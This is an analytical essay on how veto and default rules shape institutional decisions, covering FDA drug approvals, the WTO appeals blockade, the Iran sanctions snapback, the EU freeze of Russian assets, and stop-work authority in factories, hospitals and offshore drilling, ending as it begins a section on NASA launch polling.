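FDA's breakthrough therapy programme gives companies with promising drugs more advice and attention from senior staff. According to a study discussed in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), the programme shortened late-stage development by about 23%, and the researchers found no evidence of worse safety. Extra attention during development may therefore save time without leaving hard questions for the last few weeks before a decision.

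### When superiors overrule the reviewers

An FDA review looks like one of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies because a drug passes from specialist reviewers to successive managers, but an FDA manager can approve a drug that the reviewers rejected.

In May 2016, the FDA missed its deadline to decide on eteplirsen, a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys. The drug stayed off the market. Its main trial had included only 12 patients, the FDA's outside advisers had narrowly voted that the evidence was inadequate, and the agency's reviewers opposed approval.

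In July 2016, Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen, a drug meant to restore dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. She thought the small increase in dystrophin in patients' muscles was reasonably likely to help them. In 12 boys in one study, the average level had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal after 48 weeks. The reviewers doubted that such a small change would have any noticeable effect.

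Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, appealed through FDA's procedure for scientific disputes. The chair of the board that examined the case, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, also disagreed with Woodcock. Commissioner Robert Califf had the final decision. In a published memorandum that September, he deferred to Woodcock's authority and judgment. FDA approved the drug three days later on the condition that Sarepta study the drug's benefits further.

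The reviewers therefore had no veto, and neither did the dispute board. Unger could delay the approval for about two months because FDA waited for the appeal. The procedure also recorded the disagreement, so doctors and later investigators could see that the approval rested on a contested judgment. Woodcock's choice is harder to judge, because the evidence was thin but patients with a fatal disease could reasonably accept more uncertainty than healthy people taking a sedative.

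### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a faster review scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. FDA promised voucher holders a decision within one or two months on a drug that matched one of the government's national priorities. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that FDA awarded 22 vouchers. Companies could submit evidence in stages and had closer contact with FDA, and a multidisciplinary council took part in the review.

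Those features might have saved time without weakening the review, as in the breakthrough programme. Peter Stein, a former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, was unconvinced and called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that other experts questioned how FDA chose the winners. Even industry groups wanted more transparency.

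The FDA awarded no new vouchers after Makary left in May 2026. By November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) described the voucher pilot as quietly shelved, although the health department told reporters it was continuing.

It is too early to know whether the faster reviews led to worse decisions. If the first safety problem typically takes about four years to appear, most of the evidence will arrive around 2030. Even then, 22 drugs is a very small sample. If FDA approved all of them and each had a 5% risk of a serious problem, the rate among ordinary approvals in Carpenter's corrected study, three or more would have problems by chance about one time in ten. Finding three drugs with serious problems therefore would not show that the scheme had tripled the risk.

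Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency has more than 1,000 open jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025. Under the 1938 rule, a shortage of reviewers could have put unexamined drugs on sale. Today a shortage is more likely to keep useful drugs off the market, but a first human trial can still begin if nobody at FDA examines the plan within 30 days.

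## Reversed consensus in trade disputes and Iran sanctions

Vacancies have also disabled the appeals court for trade disputes between countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, began work in 1995 and replaced a looser system under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. Under GATT, a panel of trade experts heard each complaint and wrote a report, which became binding only if the member countries adopted it by consensus. The losing country took part in that decision, so it could block a ruling against itself. A country facing a complaint could also stop the others from setting up a panel.

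The WTO's founders reversed the rule. Members now adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or they all agree to reject it. They adopt a ruling on appeal within 30 days unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection would need the winner's support, so adoption is practically automatic.

A country that faces a complaint can still delay a panel, but only once. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at another meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

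### The decision that kept its veto

The WTO's dispute rules kept ordinary consensus for other decisions, including appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court. Consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so this is a halt-by-any rule. The court has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. Judges serve for four years and may serve a second term. The rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, but nobody takes office by default if the members cannot agree.

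The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court since 2017, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The US argues that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The rulings it disputes include some on American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees. As terms ended, the court fell below three judges in December 2019. The last judge's term expired in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

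Automatic adoption of rulings may have made this fight more likely. A country that disliked a ruling could no longer block it, and changing the underlying treaty would have required the agreement of countries that had benefited from the ruling. Lamp (2025) points out in *Arrested norm development* that members largely failed to negotiate new rules while the dispute system was extraordinarily active. This created the impression that judges were developing most of WTO law, which led to a backlash. Appointments were among the few decisions that a single dissatisfied member could still block. Blocking them is a crude remedy because it also denies an appeals court to countries whose disputes don't involve the United States.

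### Appeals that never end

Once a country appeals, members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, and without judges the appeal never ends. A losing country can therefore stop a ruling against itself by *appealing into the void*, as trade lawyers call it, much as it could by objecting under GATT.

Either of two defaults could have prevented the problem. Judges could have stayed in office until members agreed on their successors, or a panel's report could have taken effect if the appeal ran too long. The rules already limit appeals to 90 days, but they provide no outcome for an appeal that takes longer. The first default would have favoured members who liked the existing judges, and the second would have favoured whoever had won before the panel, but either would have made the blockade much less useful to a losing country.

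By April 2025, the WTO had counted 32 panel rulings that countries had appealed to the Appellate Body when it could not hear them, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. The United States had brought two of those disputes, and other members had brought 11 against it. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time. It also appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act to the same body, which had no members.

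Losing countries do not always use this power. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) catalogues disputes from 2020 to 2022 and finds that countries sometimes took their appeals to arbitration or chose not to appeal. The possibility of an appeal into the void can still affect negotiations. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December. The postponement gives them time to settle, but a country that dislikes the report can still threaten such an appeal.

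### A substitute court for willing countries

In 2020, the EU and several other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants agree to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. WTO rules already allowed arbitration, and an arbitrator's award binds both sides without a vote by the other members, so neither the missing judges nor an American objection can stop the process. The first case concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

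The MPIA restores appeals only between countries that have given up the option of appealing into the void. A country that expects to lose important cases has a reason to stay out, and the United States has not joined. The EU has therefore also given itself the power to retaliate against a country that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration. This may deter some countries, but a small economy can put far less pressure on a trading partner than the EU can.

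The blockade hasn't removed the legal reasoning that the United States objects to. IISD found that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative. However, a losing country can prevent any panel ruling from becoming binding.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. Members brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024 but far below the 39 in 2018. They have also discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals to a body that cannot hear them but leave no court to correct a panel's mistakes. Amending the dispute rules also requires consensus, so a country that benefits from the current arrangement could block that reform.

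### A veto that restores sanctions

In 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the sanctions in earlier resolutions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China would probably have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

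Resolution 2231 avoided that problem with a procedure called *snapback*. A party to the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran had significantly failed to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, or the Council never voted, the old sanctions returned when the 30 days ended.

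A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, even if all 14 other members wanted to keep them lifted. This is close to reverse consensus, except that only the permanent members had this power. Russia and China had voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015, but in September 2025 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called snapback a "trap" for Iran, CBS News reported.

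### August and September 2025

The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran had broken the deal. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium, and returned to serious negotiations.

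According to Security Council Report (2025), South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September but did not immediately schedule a vote because talks were continuing. When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported keeping the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

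On 26 September, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. France opposed it because Iran had not restored cooperation with the IAEA or explained where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The proposal failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

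Each vote drew only four votes in favour, well short of the nine required, so no country needed to use its veto. The default still decided the outcome, because Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, even though the nine members who voted against continued relief were just enough to pass one. Some members might also have voted differently if the United States, the United Kingdom and France had not been able to restore the sanctions anyway.

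### Who decides whether the complaint was valid?

Russia, China and Iran dispute that the sanctions returned. Before the first vote, Russia argued that there was no legal, political or procedural reason for snapback and accused the three European countries of chronically violating the deal. China blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. It said this had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left it no choice but to reduce its compliance. Iran denied breaching the deal and called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void." All three maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it.

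The British representative replied that a party needed only to notify the Council of what it believed was a significant failure by Iran. France argued that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, had exceeded every limit in the deal, and had restricted inspections. The United States added that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions later.

The British have the stronger case on the wording of the procedure, because the resolution required a belief, not a court finding. The claim that the three countries lost their right to complain by failing to keep their own promises is harder to settle, because nobody had authority to rule on it. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. Most Council members thought the United States no longer counted as a party, and the Council's president took no action. In 2025, South Korea did introduce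 the required resolution. The procedure protected the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto once a valid complaint arrived, but it included no way to resolve a dispute over whether the complaint was valid.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Most of the Council holds that the restored resolutions also revived a sanctions committee, on which all Council members sit, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee approves its reports by consensus, often through a *no-objection procedure* that works like NATO's silence procedure.

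In March 2026, the United States held the Council's presidency and tried to add a briefing on the committee's work to the monthly programme. China and Russia blocked the programme and the committee's draft report, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The United States called the meeting anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost, because procedural decisions need nine votes and no country can veto them. Much the same happened in June under Colombia's presidency.

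The table shows how the voting rule for each step affected the outcome.

| Step | What it requires | Result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt someone from the asset freeze | No objection in the committee | 13 requests passed |
| Add names to the sanctions list | Consensus in the committee | China and Russia blocked an American proposal |
| Appoint the experts | Consensus in the committee | China and Russia blocked eight candidates |
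| Report to the Council | Consensus in the committee | China and Russia blocked reports in March and June |
| Put a briefing on the agenda | Nine votes, with no right of veto | Passed twice, 11 to 2 with two abstentions |
| Extend the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed, with 11 votes in favour |

The committee's rule makes it easier to relax the sanctions than to enforce them. Security Council Report found that China and Russia responded to each exemption request with a letter restating that they did not recognise the committee, but the requests still went through. The two countries had no reason to block exemptions from sanctions they opposed, but adding a name to the list or appointing an expert needed their cooperation.

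The experts' mandate also had an expiry date, which the committee did not. Renewing it required an ordinary resolution, so Russia and China could veto the renewal, although they had been unable to veto snapback. They did so on 17 September 2026, nine days before the mandate ran out. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the panel had by then spent a year without members because the Council could not agree on appointments. Russia told the Council that the meeting had no legal basis, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). But the resolution would have passed if Russia and China had stayed away.

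Russia had ended the expert panel on North Korea with a similar veto in 2024 (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). Eleven countries then set up their own team to monitor those sanctions. By 1 October 2026, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). As with trade arbitration, willing countries can do some of the work without the objectors. They can publish evidence but cannot add anyone to the UN's sanctions list.

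### How far countries observe the sanctions

Governments are divided on compliance. The EU and the United Kingdom quickly restored their own sanctions to match the UN's. The 13 exemption requests also suggest some governments treat the asset freeze as binding, because they would otherwise have little reason to ask permission. China and Russia, however, do not consider themselves bound.

VOA reported that the United States accuses Russia of violating the restored resolutions by repeatedly buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026. The United States supports the sanctions, and the UN has no expert panel on Iran to investigate the accusations. The veto therefore makes violations harder to establish and to punish.

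China's oil purchases are weaker evidence of defiance, because the restored UN resolutions do not generally ban buying Iranian crude. Chinese refiners were buying more than 1.5 million barrels of it a day before the sanctions returned, and the government said it would go on buying, according to The Soufan Center (2025). The main legal threat to this trade comes from American sanctions. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 also makes it harder to tell how much the UN sanctions have changed Iran's trade.

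The sanctions are now legally difficult to remove, at least for the countries that recognise them, because the Council would have to pass another resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto. If nobody had complained before 18 October 2025, the old UN sanctions on Iran would have ended permanently. After the complaint, Iran needed the agreement of every permanent member to end them.

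### Where a veto comes back

A country that cannot block a final decision can still undermine it by blocking something the decision depends on. Automatic adoption of trade rulings did little for a winning country once its opponent could stall the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Automatically restoring the Iran sanctions did not put anyone in place to investigate violations. Both processes relied on posts that stayed empty unless every country with a veto agreed to fill them.

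Anyone who wants to remove a veto therefore has to check what happens by default at each necessary step, including appointments, renewals and appeals. For instance, the experts' mandate could have been set to last as long as the sanctions, with existing experts staying on until the committee replaced them. That would have closed two of the gaps, but it would not have supplied the first group of experts after a ten-year break.

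Better defaults cannot make an unwilling country comply, but some decisions depend less on its cooperation than others. A country that wins a trade case can ultimately raise tariffs on imports from the loser. Sanctions on Iran depend on many governments restricting their own companies' trade, so a country that can no longer block the sanctions can still weaken them by ignoring them.

Enforcement was easier for the EU with Russia's central bank assets, because it already held them. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it froze about €210 billion of these assets, mostly in Belgium. The freeze was part of its ordinary sanctions, which all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so a single government could release the money by refusing to renew. Constructive abstention did not remove that risk, because a government that wanted the freeze to end could still vote no.

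On 12 December 2025, the EU moved its freeze on Russian central bank assets to a different legal basis. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) relies on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority, normally 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. The states launched the written procedure by a "very clear majority," according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). According to NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025), the freeze no longer needs renewal, so neither Hungary nor Slovakia can end it alone.

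Under the change, the assets stay frozen unless enough governments agree to release them, whereas before they were released unless every government agreed to keep them frozen. A single government can no longer end the freeze with a veto, but the change could also make the assets harder to return as part of a peace settlement.

Removing the veto did not settle how the EU could use the frozen assets. Belgium strongly resisted a plan to use them for a loan to Ukraine, according to AFP's *EU states lift hurdle on Russian assets* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU exceeded its powers by treating the freeze as an economic emergency measure, because it is mainly foreign policy. If the EU's court agreed and annulled the regulation behind the freeze, the EU would again need unanimity to keep the assets frozen.

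## Factories, hospitals and oil rigs where anyone may stop the work

Factory workers, nurses and drillers who may stop a job often have seconds to decide, while a government that vetoes a resolution has usually had days or weeks. The people these workers delay may also control their pay or their next contract.

### The cord at Toyota

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines pull a cord when they see a problem. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that most pulls stop nothing, despite a popular belief that any worker can stop the whole factory this way. A pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light that shows a team leader where to go. The line keeps moving toward a fixed position that marks the end of the current work cycle. The leader and the worker have about 5 to 30 seconds to solve the problem before the line gets there. If they do, the leader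 pulls the cord again and the line never stops.

The pull starts a clock, as a utility's filing does at FERC, but here the work stops if the team leader doesn't answer in time. But a leader who does answer can cancel the stop. As the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System* defines it, the supervisor judges whether there is time to fix the problem and, if so, resets the signal. A leader with a quota to meet could reset it too readily, so the system also depends on what the company expects of its team leaders.

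The delay makes stops less harmful as well as rarer. At the fixed position, workers all along the line are between tasks, so a stop doesn't cause new mistakes by interrupting someone mid-job. The stop also affects only one segment of the line, because small buffers keep the next segment supplied for a few minutes. Even a short stop is disruptive, since everyone has to get back in sync afterwards.

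Suppose that stopping a segment costs 100, a team leader's visit costs 1, a defect that continues down the line costs 600, and a pull of the cord always catches the defect. If every pull stopped the line, a worker should pull only when the chance of a defect was above about one in six. If leaders settle 95% of pulls before the line stops, the average pull costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, and a worker should pull whenever the chance is above one in a hundred. Workers can therefore pull the cord over slight doubts that would not justify a stop.

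Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant for a figure of 5,000 cord pulls a day. A 2007 BBC story reported about 2,000 a week at the same plant. The rates differ more than tenfold, perhaps because workers also pull the cord for missing parts and those pulls were counted differently in the two figures. Both figures are for pulls, and the number of actual stops must be far lower. At 2,000 cars a day and 55 seconds a car, the plant needs about 31 hours of line time a day, spread over more than one line. A rate of 5,000 pulls a day means one pull every 22 seconds of line time. If each pull stopped a line for 22 seconds, building the same cars would take twice as long at that rate and 8% longer at the BBC's.

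Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had a similar cord but pulled it only twice a week, according to the BBC, which blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who writes about Toyota's methods, gave Lean Blog a fuller explanation. Ford had hired former Toyota people and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had no team leaders, and that the role might disappear unless it proved worthwhile. Liker thinks the plan could have worked with more time, but he can't prove it.

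Problems that nobody stops work to fix still have to be fixed later. In July 2024, Carlos Tavares, then head of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed repairs after assembly. He said that when the backlog gets bad enough, you have to "stop the main plant" to clear it, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026).

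### A hospital copies the cord

Executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle visited Toyota in 2002 and decided to build a similar system for stopping work. Cathie Furman, who ran the hospital's quality programme, recalled a fear that mistakes in health care were so common that "we would never get the line started again." Her account appears in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from a book about the hospital.

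Any employee who sees something that could harm a patient must halt it at once and file a Patient Safety Alert by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes the hospital's response. A safety specialist is on call day and night. For the most serious alerts, classed as red, a senior executive goes to the scene and decides whether to take the people involved off work. The hospital aimed to resolve red alerts within 24 hours, orange within 72 hours and yellow within a week.

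An early case tested whether executives would back the staff. A nurse was about to start a patient's chemotherapy when she noticed that two tests the protocol required were missing. The doctor twice told her to go ahead anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor she was right. When the doctor berated her over the phone, she reported that too, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked her personally, and the story spread quickly.

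At first, only "significant" events counted as alerts. If the responding executive thought an event didn't qualify, Furman had to agree before anyone could overrule the alert, and she took doubtful cases to the chief executive. This protected the person who had spoken up, but staff and executives spent time arguing over what was significant that they could have spent fixing the problem. In February 2005, the hospital began accepting any concern about a patient's safety or well-being. About 1% of alerts were red and 8% orange. The rest were yellow, and could be about anything from a slow elevator to an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

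The change came three months after the hospital's worst failure. In November 2004, 69-year-old Mary McClinton came in for a procedure on a brain aneurysm. Three identical bowls of clear liquid stood on the preparation table, and a technician filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of dye. McClinton died 19 days later. Some staff had seen the bowls before that day and wondered whether the set-up was safe, but hadn't said anything. They probably knew they could, because in informal surveys at the start of that year, everyone had heard of the alerts and about a third of employees had raised one.

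Staff who kept quiet said that they had reported a problem before and seen nothing change, that they expected colleagues to shun them, or that reporting took too long. Nurses also feared doctors' anger, and doctors did not want to be disloyal to one another.

### More alerts, and fewer claims

According to the book, staff raised more than 15,000 alerts between 2002 and about 2010. The 50,000th came in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*, and by the end of that year staff were raising an average of 879, apparently per month. Furman had told a conference that the hospital and its clinics handled about a million patient visits a year, according to Beresford's *Hospital patient safety initiatives borrow from transportation industry*. Together, these figures give roughly one alert for every 95 visits. If 1% of alerts were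 still red, an executive would have had to rush to the scene about nine times a month, which is a burden but probably not enough to bring the hospital to a halt.

A rising number of alerts could mean more danger, more willingness to report it, or a looser definition of what counts as an alert. The last two probably explain much of the growth here. Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare the hospital with others. After McClinton's death, the *Seattle Times* noted that Virginia Mason had reported more harmful events over three years than the city's three other major hospitals, but a state health official said that Virginia Mason was generally more conscientious about reporting them.

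Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the right to stop. The period starts six months after a notorious death, when claims may have been unusually high. The hospital had also begun to tell patients about errors early and apologise for them. Furman said that only about one in eight patients harmed by an error sued, so apologies could have reduced claims even if just as many patients were harmed. During the same years, the hospital tied executives' pay to safety and reorganised much of its work along Toyota's lines. An executive quoted in *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* credits much of the hospital's success to that whole approach and gives the alerts as one example.

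The link between an alert and a specific fix is much clearer. The investigation of McClinton's death led the hospital to put the antiseptic on swab sticks, so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. Other hospitals that also used unlabelled bowls changed their procedures after hearing about the case.

By 2013, after a decade of encouragement from the hospital's leaders, 80% of staff who answered its safety survey agreed that people speak up freely about threats to patients, but one in five still did not. Participation had risen from 16% in 2004 to 88%, so earlier answers came from a much smaller and perhaps unrepresentative group.

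### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was preparing to leave a newly drilled well called Macondo. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. The crew first had to check that the cement would hold back the oil and gas. They used a *negative pressure test*, which simulates conditions in the well after the rig has gone and shows whether anything is pushing up from below.

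Bromwich (2011), in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, told Congress that a federal panel had found a pressure difference in the first test between the drill pipe and the kill line, another pipe connecting the rig to the well. This difference was a serious warning that either the cement or the test had failed. The crew discussed it and ran a second test on the kill line. After watching for 30 minutes and seeing no flow, they attributed the difference to a "bladder effect," a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m. they accepted the test and continued work.

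The cement had failed. Oil and gas began to enter the well, but the crew did not realise it until 9:42 p.m., seven minutes before the first explosion. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf.

Transocean's policy gave everyone on board the Deepwater Horizon "the obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring," but nobody did so that day. The panel considered this a contributing cause of the blowout, but found no evidence that crew members knew of the multiple anomalies over the last two days, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* (2011). BP had not told Transocean about several decisions that made the cement job riskier, so the people who saw the strange pressure reading lacked some of the best reasons to doubt their explanation for it.

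There was also pressure to save money. The well was more than $58 million over budget, and BP judged its drilling staff partly on costs but had no comparable measure for safety. On the day of the blowout, a contractor who was worried about a later step suggested an extra cleaning run. A BP manager, John Guide, replied that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed." People rarely find out whether a precaution was needed, and anyone thinking of stopping the whole job could have expected a similar answer.

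The panel's simpler explanation for the crucial mistake was that the crew thought the test had succeeded, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered. Protecting people from reprisals gives them no reason to stop a job they believe is safe.

A required second opinion might have done more. BTW Media cites court testimony that BP's well-site leader had the final decision on the test. According to a finding published by National Academies Press, the rig was sending its data to shore, but nobody in authority at BP's offices or the regulator had to examine the results before work continued. With no objection from shore, the operation went ahead. If the rig had needed explicit approval from an engineer who had not taken part in the discussion, it would have had to wait for a reply. That engineer might also have accepted the bladder effect as an explanation, but would at least have had to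 look at the readings.

### A duty to stop

After the blowout, the government required offshore operators to grant stop-work authority. The current rule, published in the eCFR, gives everyone on a facility "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work that creates an imminent risk. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticises calling stopping work a "responsibility." A worker who stops the job may face anger over the cost, and one who lets it continue may be blamed for an accident. Some will avoid situations in which they might notice a hazard. British safety representatives have no legal duty to stop work, and Norwegian ones are not liable for losses when they stop it.

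Virginia Mason imposes a duty too, apparently with better results. The duty can help junior staff, who can tell an angry superior that the rules gave them no choice. But the hospital also announced after McClinton's death that it would not blame any individual. Workers have more reason to keep their doubts to themselves if their company imposes the duty without that promise.

The Board also objects to the requirement that danger be imminent. Complex operations rely on several barriers, and the Board thinks losing a critical one should justify a stop even if the others are holding. When the crew accepted the pressure test, the explosion was still two hours away. The rule defines imminent risk broadly, as anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm, and a lawyer might argue that a doubtful cement barrier qualifies. But a driller deciding on the spot is more likely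 to remember the word "imminent" than its definition. The word "significant" caused a similar problem at Virginia Mason.

### Paralysis or silence?

The evidence suggests that people use the right to stop work too rarely. Federal investigators found that contractors on a platform owned by Black Elk Energy did not stop work before a fatal explosion in 2012 because they feared losing their jobs. Workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California had described similar fears to the Chemical Safety Board after a fire there in 1999. All 24 people on the Black Elk platform worked for contractors, as did 118 of the 126 on the Deepwater Horizon. A contractor's employee can lose a job more easily than the client's own staff, and often knows less about the client's plans.

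Accident reports exaggerate the problem, though, because investigators go to places where nobody stopped in time, and a successful stop rarely gets an inquiry. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study in Romania, found many small stops that prevented errors but never entered the hospital's incident system. An intensive care nurse described pausing to ask for confirmation whenever a label did not match a chart or a dose looked wrong. Laboratory staff withdrew samples whose labels did not match the register.

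The comparison between Toyota and Ford avoids this bias because nobody chose the plants because they had had accidents. It still rests on one news story about two plants, one of which had just opened. But differences in quality are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap, and Liker's account suggests Ford's workers had reason to doubt that help would keep coming.

Paralysis is a danger where stops are expensive and problems are common. Liker and his co-author David Meier advise companies not to install cords until production is stable and there are enough team leaders to respond. Otherwise, the people who answer the calls get more than they can handle. Lean Blog describes a hospital that sent its stop-the-line calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. Staff there are likely to give up on the system well before they make enough calls to paralyse the hospital. The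 health system PeaceHealth instead trained nearly 100 employees to answer its "Safety STOP" calls alongside their normal jobs. One of them got a call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

Few stops can mean that all is well or that people have given up on stopping the work. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, thought a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Managers can check which by comparing the number of stops with the number of defects found later. If repairs pile up at the end of the line and nobody pulls the cord, workers are letting problems pass.

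### Who can restart the work

The cost of a stop, and therefore people's willingness to call one, depends heavily on the restart rule.

| Setting | Who can stop the work | Who can let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota assembly line | Any worker, at the next fixed position | The team leader can cancel the stop if the problem is solved in time |
| Virginia Mason | Any employee | An executive decides whether staff return to work, and the board closes red alerts |
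| US offshore rigs | Anyone on board | The person on the rig with "ultimate work authority," whom management chooses |
| UK offshore rigs | The regulator, after two or more safety representatives raise an imminent risk | The regulator |
| Norwegian offshore rigs | A safety representative, if the danger is immediate and there is no other way to avert it | The labour inspectorate |
| Australian offshore rigs | A safety representative, if no supervisor is available | The regulator, if either side asks for an inspection |

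When work is easy to restart, stopping it is less daunting because a mistaken stop does little harm, but the stop is also easier to dismiss. On an American rig, the person with ultimate work authority can restart the job as soon as they decide there is no imminent danger, and can record the decision afterwards. Workers may report unsafe conditions, but the rule does not require work to stay halted during an investigation. The Chemical Safety Board worries that managers will restart too soon to save money, or because they are too far from the work to understand it. Distance should be a smaller problem, because the rule requires this person to be on the facility. The financial pressure is more serious, because the company that loses money during the stop also chooses who can end it.

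Furman admitted that some executives at Virginia Mason just wanted to get rid of an alert and tried to close it before the safety specialist was satisfied. Since January 2007, the executive responsible for a red alert has had to present the solution to a committee of the hospital's board, which sometimes demands more work. The board receives updates monthly, so treatment presumably does not wait for its approval. That approval applies to the lasting repair, and the hospital can resume care quickly without treating the problem as solved.

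A regulator's approval is harder for a company to influence, but waiting for an inspector makes every stop expensive. That may be why Norway gives the power to stop work to elected representatives and limits it to immediate dangers. A worker with a vague doubt about a pressure reading would have trouble using it.

The Board's proposal for American rigs falls between the two. The regulator would step in only when workers and managers disagree about whether it is safe to resume. If they agree, work could restart within minutes; otherwise it would stay stopped until an inspector had looked at the evidence. Managers in a hurry would have good reason to convince the person who stopped the job, because that would usually be quicker than waiting for the inspector.

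## NASA launch approval, dissent and appeal

NASA uses a proceed-by-all rule for rocket launches. Late in the countdown, the launch director polls the teams responsible for the rocket, the spacecraft, the weather and safety, and each has to answer "go." A single "no go" or missing answer holds the launch, whereas work on an oil rig continues until somebody stops it.

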